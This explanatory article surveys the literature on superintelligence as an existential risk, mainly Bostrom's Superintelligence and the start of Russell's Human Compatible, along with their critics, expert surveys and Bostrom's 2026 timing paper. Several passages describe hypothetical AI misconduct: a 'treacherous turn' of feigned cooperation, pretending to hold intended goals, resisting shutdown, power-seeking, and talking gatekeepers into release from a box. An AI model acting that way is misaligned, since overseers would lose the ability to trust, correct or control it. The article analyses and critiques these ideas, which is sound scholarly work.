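# Superintelligence as an apocalyptic concern: the works cited for it, from Bostrom (2014) and Russell (2019) to 2026, and their effect on media and public opinion

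## Which works are cited for the claim that superintelligence could be catastrophic?

Writers who mention the warning that superintelligence could be catastrophic tend to cite the same few texts, above all *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and *Human Compatible* (2019) by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains of interest. For decades some mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have warned that people could lose control of such an intellect, and that the result might be as bad as human extinction. Journalists, politicians and pollsters have since taken up the warning.

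Writers cite these works for different reasons. In October 2026, after a researcher's resignation from the AI company Anthropic had set off a wave of alarm, the science writer Philip Ball replied in a *Prospect* magazine essay, *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, that such warnings were "nothing new". He named Bostrom's book, the prophecies of the physicist Stephen Hawking, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. His point relied only on the books' existence and dates.

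In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, the Tunisian management scholar El Louadi (2025) examined two warnings from 2025, the Yudkowsky and Soares book and *AI 2027*, an online scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues. He traced both to a "classic chain" of reasoning that he credited to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965 and to Bostrom in 2014. He looked for evidence for each link and rejected the whole chain.

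The citation listing the most works comes from philosophers. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) cite five works when describing how AI might cause extinction: Bostrom, Russell, and texts by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith and the computer scientists Dan Hendrycks and Yoshua Bengio. Over the next few paragraphs, they cite Hendrycks on misuse and accidents, such as AI help with biological weapons, and Bostrom and Russell on machines whose goals conflict with human interests. They cite only Russell for the comparison to King Midas, whose wish for gold came true too literally.

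### What the terms mean

Before his 2014 book, Bostrom (2003) defined superintelligence, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, as a mind that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. This definition excludes the chess computer Deep Blue, which was clever in only one field. It also excludes companies and the scientific community, which manage feats that no individual could, but which Bostrom thought too loosely integrated to count as intellects. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, the AI researcher Wilks (2019) quotes a weaker working definition from the 2014 book, which requires superiority only across "many very general cognitive domains".

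Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower threshold than superintelligence and means AI that can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that people can. Definitions vary. Swoboda and colleagues require good performance across a wide range of tasks, similar to a human's. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, set a considerably higher standard, requiring AI to do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. In many of the warnings, AGI leads to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that capability rises very fast.

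Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. The concern in most of this literature is that a misaligned system could harm people without being hostile, as a side effect of pursuing another goal, for instance by using up resources they need.

Existential risk has the least settled meaning of the four terms. In the wide sense, it means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) says Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. It also discusses a milder category, global catastrophic risk, usually defined as a threat of death to a significant fraction of all humans or of a serious worldwide loss of well-being. On these definitions, a plague that killed a tenth of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the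 survivors could rebuild. A world dictatorship that lasted for ages could be an existential catastrophe without killing everybody.

Few authors consistently distinguish between kinds of AI risk. Swoboda and colleagues found that Bengio used "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" interchangeably, and that Hendrycks and his co-authors used two of these terms without saying how they differ. Critics of the idea are also imprecise. The AI executive Aidan Gomez treated "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" as the same thing, and Joy Buolamwini, in her book *Unmasking AI*, moved between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without separating them. Swoboda and colleagues take "existential" to mean extinction, since that is what most people in the debate are arguing about. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), uses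 a wider sense that includes permanent collapse and inescapable dystopia. Authors who agree that AI is an existential risk may therefore disagree about whether it would kill anyone.

### The forerunners

Bostrom was late to the subject. On 15 May 1951 BBC Radio broadcast a lecture by the mathematician Alan Turing, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, in which he said that even if people could switch thinking machines off, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He raised the danger while explaining why people dislike the idea of a thinking machine, and put it under the "irrational arguments", though he granted that it could reasonably cause anxiety and expected it, if it came at all, within a thousand years. (*Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, which Turing gave on a BBC discussion programme at about the same time, is a separate talk.)

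*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. It adds that the machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, coined the phrase "intelligence explosion", and writers now cite him as a prophet of doom. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, complains that quotations usually drop both the opening and the condition, though Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* keeps the condition. Barrat also found that Good had changed his mind by 1998, when he wrote in a biographical note that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", but writers who want to cite his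 pessimism still cite the 1965 paper.

Two texts from 2008 are closer to the modern argument. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless someone explicitly counteracted these tendencies. Yudkowsky warned in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* that people overestimate how well they understand AI and so may overlook its dangers. His chapter appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited for Oxford University Press.

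Barrat's own book, *Our Final Invention* (2013), explained the full argument to general readers, from Good's intelligence explosion to what its subtitle calls the end of the human era. It came out a year before *Superintelligence*, and writers cite it far less.

### Why citations start in 2014

The works cited for this claim start with Bostrom (2014), but the idea was older. Bostrom had already written in a 2003 paper that a superintelligence might become "unstoppably powerful" and that its designers therefore had to give it human-friendly motivations. The paper appeared in a conference volume on systems research and cybernetics, where few people would come across it.

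Much of what changed with Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014 was the standing of the text. Oxford University Press published it, and Bostrom directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. The institute's notice of 18 August 2014, *Superintelligence on NYT bestseller list*, put the book in the *New York Times* top 25 for nonfiction e-books, that week ahead of Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Its blurbs include praise from Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stuart Russell. Al-Sibai (2025), in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, adds Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, to the admirers. All this made the book a highly respectable reference for academics citing an idea associated with science fiction. Barrat's book also had the argument and the alarm, but he was a filmmaker writing for a trade press. The comparison is suggestive at best, since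 the two books differ in other ways, including how much philosophy they contain.

Bostrom is a philosopher, and critics questioned his authority on AI. In 2019 Wilks advised readers of frightening articles about AI to ask first whether the author knew the technology at first hand, and he thought Bostrom's book closer to science fiction than to either engineering or philosophy. Later that year Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, published *Human Compatible*. The two books are often cited together, perhaps partly because readers who distrust a philosopher on machines can turn to Russell.

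### The standard sources

Swoboda and colleagues describe *Life 3.0*, by the physicist Max Tegmark, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as influential studies of where superintelligence might lead. Jehn and colleagues name *Superintelligence* and *The Precipice* as the books that brought the study of existential risk to a wider audience. Documents written for governments rely more on papers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment that Bengio chaired, cites *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Hendrycks and two colleagues, and *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, by Bengio and many co-authors.

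| Work | Year | Author's profession | Type of text | What writers usually cite it for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | 2014 | Philosopher | University-press book | The general case that a superintelligence could escape human control |
| Tegmark, *Life 3.0* | 2017 | Physicist | Popular book | The range of possible futures, from utopia to dystopia |
| Russell, *Human Compatible* | 2019 | Computer scientist | Popular book | The danger of giving a machine a badly stated objective |
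| Ord, *The Precipice* | 2020 | Philosopher | Popular book | The wide definition of existential risk |
| Carlsmith, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* | 2022 | Philosopher | Long report | The route from power-seeking AI to human disempowerment |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | 2023 | Computer scientists | Survey paper | A catalogue of dangers, misuse included |
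| Bengio and colleagues, *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* | 2024 | Mostly computer scientists | Short journal article | Senior scientists' call for governments to act |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, *AI 2027* | 2025 | Forecasters and a blogger | Online scenario | A dated story of an intelligence explosion |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 2025 | AI safety researchers at a nonprofit | Popular book | The claim in its most certain form |

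The list is still growing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios in which AI brings disaster gradually, cites *AI 2027* and *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, on the systemic risk that could build up from many small steps in AI development.

The writers cited for this claim are less independent than a long list of their names suggests. Russell praised Bostrom's book five years before he published his own, and he is also one of Bengio's co-authors. Bostrom edited Yudkowsky and, as Wilks noticed, borrowed from him. Jehn and colleagues, who worked from 3,437 documents that mention existential or global catastrophic risk, report that a small subset of authors wrote many of the articles. This does not make the argument wrong, but Bostrom, Russell and Bengio had read one another, so their agreement counts for less than it would if each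 had reached it alone.

### Three uses of a citation

A writer may cite one of these works to support the claim, to show that people believe it, or to argue against it, and the footnote often looks the same.

Rendall and colleagues, who write about rivalry between the United States and China, cite Bostrom and Russell "for overviews" in their opening footnote. This is hard to check because it cites two whole books for a whole thesis. Their later notes are easier to check. They cite Bostrom and Russell, with page numbers, on machines that follow the objective they were given instead of the one their makers meant, Omohundro on why gaining power helps with almost any goal, and Carlsmith on why unplugging a machine might fail. They also cite the philosopher David Thorstad for the case against an intelligence explosion. Readers can find and judge the arguments on the cited pages, but they won't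 find reports of what a superintelligence has done, because Bostrom and Russell had none to observe.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) quotes a one-sentence statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, and notes that many senior researchers endorsed it. Their endorsement is good evidence that serious people are worried, but poor evidence for the institute's own view that smarter-than-human AI built this decade would bring an "unprecedented catastrophe", because a person can sign a statement about taking a risk seriously without thinking the disaster likely.

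Critics have not always described these works accurately. In *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage complained of abundant "mischaracterizations" of the book's ideas and those of its endorsers. El Louadi is open to the same criticism. He credits Good and Bostrom with a chain that ends in "lethal misalignment", but the lethal outcome comes from Bostrom. Good's 1965 paper contributes the idea of an intelligence explosion and only a passing condition about control.

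The uses can also appear together. In his talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (Idle Words, 2016), the web developer Maciej Cegłowski set out the premises of Bostrom's book in order to argue against them. In the same passage, he named Hawking and Musk to explain why he was addressing the scenario at all, saying that enough people took it seriously that he had to take those people seriously.

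## What does Bostrom's Superintelligence argue, and where is it weakest?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that the first machine to become far more intelligent than people might take control of the world. Unless its builders had chosen its goals with great care, it might then wipe out humanity as a side effect. The book is weakest on how fast machines would improve, which its argument depends on most heavily. If they went from human level to far beyond it within days, one system could get far ahead of every rival, whereas over decades people would have time to notice and correct mistakes. Bostrom thought a fast rise more likely, but nobody had measured the quantity that determines the speed.

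Bostrom wrote in the preface that "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong", but that he thought the alternatives, including ignoring the subject, were worse. His argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close. He thought one was somewhat likely this century and said that nobody could predict the date with any precision.

### The argument in seven steps

1. Several routes lead to superintelligence. Engineers might write it as software, copy a human brain into a computer in fine detail (whole brain emulation), enhance human biology, connect brains to computers, or improve the networks and organizations through which people think together. Having several routes raises the chance that at least one works. Machines have the most room to grow, because neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, some ten million times slower than a microprocessor, and because software is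 easy to copy.
2. Once a machine reaches roughly human level, the rest of the climb may be short. Bostrom's name for this climb is the takeoff. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days.
3. A quick takeoff could give one project a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for "complete world domination". The winner could then form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top.
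4. The winning machine need not want what people want. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on an island.
5. Machines with very different final goals would still favour many of the same means. This is instrumental convergence. Bostrom lists five such means: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.
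6. Good behaviour during testing would prove little. A machine with bad goals would have reason to cooperate while it was weak and to strike once nobody could stop it, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.
7. A harmless-sounding goal could still end in disaster. A machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into a grin, a result Bostrom calls perverse instantiation. A machine told to make as many paperclips as possible might turn the Earth, and then much of the universe, into paperclips and the factories that make them. He calls this second danger infrastructure profusion.

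Bostrom argues that asking the paperclip machine for fewer paperclips may not make it safe. If its owners want at least a million, the machine can make a million but never be absolutely certain that it has succeeded, so making more always raises its chance of success a little. If they want exactly a million, it stops there and starts recounting and inspecting them, and it may build ever more computers to check whether it has overlooked something. Telling it to settle for any plan with a 95 percent chance of success may not help either, because the first such plan it considers might be one that uses up all available resources. Bostrom says people find it much easier to convince themselves that they have found a safe goal than to find one, though he does not conclude that finding one is impossible.

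Bostrom argues that a superintelligent machine would pursue the goal its programmers actually wrote into it, even if it knew they had intended something else. Many readers object that such a machine would surely know what its makers had meant. Bostrom agrees that it might, but argues that this knowledge would give it no reason to change course. The machine might even use the knowledge to pretend it had the goal they intended.

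Bostrom illustrates the treacherous turn with a scenario. Driverless vehicles and military robots have accidents, which become rarer as engineers make the systems smarter. Everybody learns that smarter AI is safer. People who predicted disaster look foolish, large industries depend on further progress, and a promising new system passes all its tests. Bostrom argues that the lesson could be true of weak systems but false of strong ones, and that nothing in the record would show where it stops being true.

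### Two families of remedy

Bostrom divides the possible safeguards into capability control, which limits what a machine can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. The builders would have to put either kind in place before the machine became superintelligent, because afterwards the machine could resist them.

| Method | Family | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Capability control | Cut the machine off from the outside world except through a narrow channel | The machine may talk its human gatekeepers into releasing it |
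| Incentives | Capability control | Make good behaviour pay, for example by surrounding the machine with others of similar power | It fails if one machine outgrows the others |
| Stunting | Capability control | Restrict the machine's hardware, abilities or information | A superintelligence could infer a great deal from scraps |
| Tripwires | Capability control | Shut the machine down at any sign of dangerous activity | An impatient team may simply switch it back on |
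| Direct specification | Motivation selection | Write down the rules or values the machine must follow | Words such as "harm" and "pleasure" resist exact definition |
| Domesticity | Motivation selection | Give the machine modest goals with little effect on the world | Someone has to define "little effect" |
| Indirect normativity | Motivation selection | Give the machine a procedure for working out what people would want on reflection | Builders must still get the machine to adopt that aim |
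| Augmentation | Motivation selection | Start from a mind with decent motives, such as a human one, and make it cleverer | The motives may not survive, and AI written from scratch has no such starting point |

Bostrom treats capability control mainly as a stopgap for the development period. One such control is a tripwire he calls the "Ethernet port of Eden", a fake internet socket that shuts the machine down if it tries to connect. He considers indirect normativity especially important among the ways of choosing the machine's motives, because it would leave much of the hard philosophical work to the machine. Its goal might be to achieve whatever its makers would have wished for if they had thought about it long and hard.

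### How strong is the conclusion?

Chapter 8 is titled "Is the default outcome doom?", and Bostrom's answer is a heavily qualified yes. He says that combining the first mover's advantage, orthogonality and instrumental convergence lets one begin to see "the outlines of an argument for fearing" that existential catastrophe is a "plausible default outcome". By "default" he means what would happen without a special effort to give the machine good goals. He says the result "could easily be" rapid human extinction, but he then admits that the reasoning has loose ends, and he puts no probability on the catastrophe. Bostrom ends the chapter by calling for "grave concern" about any scenario in which one machine gains a decisive strategic advantage.

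People who summarize the book often leave out its qualifiers. Brundage, an admirer, wrote that Bostrom thinks the default outcome is "likely to be catastrophic". A ten-year retrospective in the magazine Quillette (2024) gave it as "(very likely) doom". The philosopher Gregor Betz kept the original wording in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017), which sets out the argument premise by premise and has "a plausible *default* outcome" in the conclusion. Bostrom is partly to blame, because he opens the next chapter with existential catastrophe as "the default outcome" and leaves out "plausible". The word matters because a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe would be plausible and would amply justify research on control, but would not justify telling people that they are doomed.

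The philosopher John Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), thought this the most important chapter and predicted that critics would seize on its reasoning. One gap is that orthogonality implies only that a superintelligence *could* have a destructive goal. To argue that such a goal is likely, Bostrom adds that a simple aim, such as calculating the digits of pi, is far easier to build into a machine than concern for human welfare, so a team in a hurry would end up with something simple. That was a reasonable guess about machines whose goals programmers write by hand, but it is less obviously right about systems that learn from enormous amounts of human writing.

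### The takeoff formula

Bostrom's model of the takeoff is one line long:

*rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance*

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, and it is high when each further gain takes a lot of work. Bostrom warns that the formula is only qualitative until someone specifies how to measure its terms.

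Suppose a machine starts at intelligence 1, improves at first by 0.1 a year, and does its own research, so that optimization power grows in proportion to its intelligence. How fast it improves after that depends entirely on recalcitrance.

| Recalcitrance | Growth equation | Level after 5 years | After 9 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | dI/dt = 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
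| Stays constant | dI/dt = 0.1 × I | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.72 |
| Falls in inverse proportion to intelligence | dI/dt = 0.1 × I² | 2 | 10 | Unbounded |

With rising recalcitrance, the extra effort and the extra difficulty cancel out, and the machine gains the same 0.1 every year. With constant recalcitrance, it grows like money at compound interest. With falling recalcitrance, a machine that is twice as intelligent does twice the work on a problem that is half as hard, so it improves four times as fast. Its level after t years is 1/(1 − 0.1t), which grows without limit as year ten approaches. Bostrom notes that physical limits would prevent this in a real machine. After five years the three machines stand at 1.5, 1.65 and 2, and an observer with only rough measurements might not be able to tell which path each was on.

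Bostrom's own illustration assumes that recalcitrance falls. He imagines a system that doubles in capability every 18 months under steady human effort, roughly as computing had done. It then reaches the crossover, the point beyond which it contributes more to its own improvement than people do. The next doubling takes seven and a half months. Within 17.9 months of the crossover, the system is a thousand times more capable, and at 18 months the equation gives it infinite capability.

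Bostrom suggests several reasons why recalcitrance might fall once a machine reaches human level. Its owners could buy more computers, and for about a million dollars they could give a program that ran on an ordinary PC a thousand times as much computing power. A machine that had read little could absorb the contents of the internet, though language models have already used up much of the gain available from reading, since they learn from internet text on the way to human level. Or one missing idea might have held back the whole system, so that finding it would take the machine straight past human level. Bostrom also borrows Yudkowsky's point that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein looks wide to people but may be tiny on a scale of all possible minds.

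Bostrom presents these as reasons why recalcitrance might be low. He admits that nobody knows the shape of the recalcitrance curve in the relevant region and that he cannot rule out a slow takeoff. For instance, if the first human-level machine already needed an expensive supercomputer, its owners could not cheaply give it a thousand more.

### Could a machine keep improving itself?

The most direct attack on the formula came from Sebastian Benthall, then at Berkeley's School of Information. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, treated prediction as an essential part of intelligence and asked how a machine could get better at it by changing only itself. He modelled the machine as a Bayesian reasoner, which starts with some degree of belief in each hypothesis (its prior) and updates these beliefs as data arrive. Such a machine has four ways to improve:

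- It could calculate its updates more accurately, but it cannot do better than a perfect calculation.
- It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start from a better prior, but without new data it has no intelligent way to choose one.
- It could get better data, but for that it has to deal with the outside world, at whatever cost the world imposes.

Benthall concluded that rewriting its own algorithms would not improve a machine enough to cause an intelligence explosion, and that people worried about AI should focus instead on who controls hardware and data. He also calculated that if recalcitrance rises with intelligence, growth is linear instead of exponential.

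Benthall was wrong to say that Bostrom never mentions this possibility. Bostrom discusses diminishing returns as the easy improvements run out, and argues that a fast takeoff could happen even with moderately rising recalcitrance if effort rose quickly enough. The better reply to Benthall is that a limit on reasoning does not tell us how far humans fall short of it. A machine might far surpass them before it came near that limit. Bostrom's machine also buys hardware and reads, so it does not rely only on its own reasoning. Benthall acknowledged that his argument was "not a decisive" one, and it is strongest against the idea that a program could become superintelligent just by thinking about its own code.

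David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, made a broader case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argued that good ideas become harder to find as a field matures, that one slow stage can hold up a whole process, and that physical resources run out. His best-known evidence is that doubling the density of computer chips at the usual rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This undermines Bostrom's illustration, which assumed that steady effort had produced the doublings.

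The eighteenfold rise in research effort may not rule out an explosion, because the number of transistors on a chip rose more than a millionfold over the same period. Measured in transistors, each unit of effort produced far more at the end than at the beginning, and recalcitrance fell almost as steeply as in the explosive row of the table. Thorstad replies that transistors are not intelligence, and that in fields such as chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in performance. By that measure, recalcitrance rose. Whether this history supports an explosion or rules one out therefore depends on the unit of intelligence, which Bostrom's formula does not specify. His critics have shown that the model gives little reason to expect a fast takeoff, though not that one is impossible.

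Brundage's review cites Katja Grace, who found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it improve much faster, which weakens the link between optimization power and results. It also cites a related doubt from Yoshua Bengio, who would later join those warning of catastrophe. In 2015 he suspected that complexity might limit AI to roughly human intelligence, with quicker access to knowledge.

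### One winner or many?

A fast takeoff produces a single winner only if the leading project's head start over its nearest rival is longer than the takeoff. Bostrom compared when rival powers acquired six twentieth-century technologies, including the fission bomb and human spaceflight, and found gaps of 1 to 60 months. A takeoff lasting days would therefore almost certainly produce a single winner. One lasting decades would leave several projects close together, and one lasting months could produce either result.

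The economist Robin Hanson doubted that one project could advance vastly faster than the rest of the world. In his view, "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks by means of many separate modules, so there is no single place to improve it. Bostrom answers that a machine would escape some of the problems that slow down human organizations. Its parts would all share one goal, and none of them would leak secrets or leave for a competitor. A rival that fell far enough behind might also lose the ability to copy the leader's methods.

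Bostrom has since supplied some evidence for Hanson's side. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he observes that it is unclear which AI developer is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. He adds that superintelligence may arrive through many small advances and deployments, with no single moment of launch. Neither remark refutes the 2014 argument, since a takeoff of days could still make a lead of months decisive. But both make the argument for a single all-powerful machine depend even more on a very fast takeoff.

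### Would different goals lead to the same means?

Instrumental convergence also depends on speed. Bostrom attaches many conditions to it. An agent may not gather more resources if doing so takes more effort than they are worth. One with reliable expert advisers may not need more intelligence of its own. An agent that has to bargain with others may benefit from changing its goals so that they will trust it. The drive to acquire everything in reach is strongest for a superintelligence with no serious rivals, so this step of the argument relies heavily on the decisive strategic advantage.

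Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means for an action to promote a goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, examined the two main kinds of account that philosophers offer. On one, an action promotes a goal by making it more probable; on the other, by fitting the goal in the right way. He argued that neither supports Bostrom's frightening conclusion.

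The best reply to Sharadin is that Bostrom's argument doesn't need a general theory of promotion. Bostrom wants to predict what a capable planner would do, and a planner has more ways to reach most goals if it can still act and has more resources. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a limited version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), showing that in simplified environments with certain symmetries, the best policy for most goals keeps options open. Their theorem concerns ideal planners, though, and engineers may never build anything close to one. Sharadin's challenge is therefore stronger against the claim that convergence is a law of all intelligent behaviour than against the modest claim that a powerful machine with long-range goals would often resist being switched off.

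A different problem with the treacherous turn is that it seems impossible to refute, because good behaviour may be a sign of cunning and so can't reassure anybody. Bostrom's own tripwires could provide evidence for or against the theory. He proposes tempting the machine with easy opportunities to misbehave, and scanning its internal processes for the moment when it first forms an intention to deceive. He also warns that some neural networks might be too opaque to scan, and suggests that this could be a reason not to use them.

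### What the experts thought

To support his claim that the subject deserved attention, Bostrom cited a survey he had run with the philosopher Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to 549 people in four groups and received 170 replies. The main question was about "human-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which they thought it was 10, 50 and 90 percent likely to arrive, assuming no great disaster interrupted science. The table gives the median answers.

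| Group | Replies | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
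| All | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The combined median estimate was a 75 percent chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years of human-level machines, and a 10 percent chance that it would follow within two. On average, respondents gave an 18 percent chance that the long-run effect on humanity would be "extremely bad", on the scale of an existential catastrophe. The most-cited authors gave it 8 percent. Bostrom warned readers not to make much of these figures, because the samples were small and perhaps unrepresentative. He put more probability than the respondents did on later dates for human-level machines, on a quick step from there to superintelligence, and on an extreme outcome, good or bad.

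Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, replied in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2016 under the headline *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity*. He objected to the sample, more than two-thirds of which had come from the two sets of conference-goers. He then asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an honoured group of senior researchers, when they thought superintelligence as Bostrom defined it would arrive. Of the 80 who answered, none chose the next ten years, 7.5 percent chose between ten and 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, and 25 percent said never.

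Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied to Etzioni in the same magazine that November. They pointed out that he had asked when superintelligence would come, not whether it would be dangerous, so his results could not support his headline. Bostrom had never claimed that superintelligence was close. They added that more than half of the respondents in the earlier survey saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out badly for humanity.

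Dafoe and Russell had the stronger argument. The two surveys hardly disagree about dates. The most-cited authors gave human-level machines a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2050 and superintelligence only a 50 percent chance of following within another 30 years. Anyone who believed that would have chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey. Etzioni's criticism of the sample is still valid, and the gap between 18 percent and 8 percent shows how much the choice of respondents mattered. Both surveys are also roughly a decade old or older, so they provide little evidence of what researchers think now.

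### Bostrom since 2014

Bostrom has kept writing since the 2014 book, though critics often cite only that one. In *Deep Utopia* (2024) he asks what would give life meaning if everything went well, once machines could do all the work and had solved the practical problems. In a more surprising 2026 paper on timing, he compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness and rejects the popular comparison with Russian roulette. He points out that some 170,000 people die every day, and that a superintelligence that cured disease and ageing could save those still living.

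In his simplest model, the average person has about 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine might hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a remaining life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, the expected remaining life is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 whenever x is below about 97 percent. That limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year estimate. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

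Bostrom's second model allows for waiting while researchers make AI safer. Suppose that launching today would carry a 50 percent risk of extinction, and that safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year. The best delay is then a little over nine years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 19 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best delay is only about eight months. In his more elaborate models, it is usually best to move quickly until the technology exists and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, because researchers can learn most about safety when they have the system to study. His slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also lists many ways a badly designed pause could backfire, such as driving the work into secret military programmes.

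*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* deliberately takes what philosophers call a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, so its numbers look appalling to anyone who cares about future generations. In 2014 Bostrom estimated that the future could hold at least 10^58 human lives, and if all of them count, even a very long delay could be worth a small reduction in risk. But his book of that year already had a section headed "The person-affecting perspective favors speed", so the 2026 paper develops an earlier idea rather than simply reversing his position. When he posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, he asked readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and said that other important factors would matter to an overall judgement. A reply in the discussion there, apparently his own, says that he would not necessarily endorse the person-affecting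 view all things considered.

Some have read the paper less cautiously. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that Bostrom thought superintelligence worth pursuing despite a "non-zero chance" that it would kill the species (Clark 2026, *Import AI 445*). That phrase understates the paper's limit of 97 percent. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström described the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and called that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom himself says that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. He also now says that it is "far from certain" that everyone would die even if people deployed a misaligned superintelligence.

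## What did Russell's Human Compatible add?

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) blamed the danger of superintelligence on a design method that he and most of his field had taught for decades, and he proposed a replacement. He gave engineers something to change by explaining why this method goes wrong as machines improve, whereas Bostrom's argument covers almost any superintelligence, however people build it.

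### An author from inside the field

Russell and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the leading university textbook on AI. The final section of the first edition, in 1995, was titled "What If We Do Succeed?" and reached no firm conclusion. By the third edition in 2010, many people had begun to consider that superhuman AI might be bad, but Russell recalls that they were mostly outsiders. By 2013 he agreed with them. In April 2014, before Bostrom's book came out, he made his concern public in a *Huffington Post* article written with Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek.

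Russell's position in the field mattered because a common reply to the warning was that people who understood the technology did not share it. He quotes a *Popular Science* headline, "Bill Gates Fears AI, but AI Researchers Know Better". All four researchers the article relied on had told the magazine that the long-term safety of AI was an important issue. After 2019, anyone who blamed the worry on ignorance also had to explain why Russell, whose textbook is the standard one in the field, shared it. His standing doesn't prove him right, because knowing how to build AI systems is different from knowing what far more capable ones would do, and researchers of comparable standing, such as Yann LeCun of Facebook, disagreed with him.

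### The standard model

Russell gives the name "standard model" to the usual approach to AI, in which engineers build a machine that optimizes, give it an objective and set it going. But people cannot state what they want completely and correctly. He calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who starved because everything he touched, including his food, turned to gold, and credits the mathematician Norbert Wiener with identifying it by 1960.

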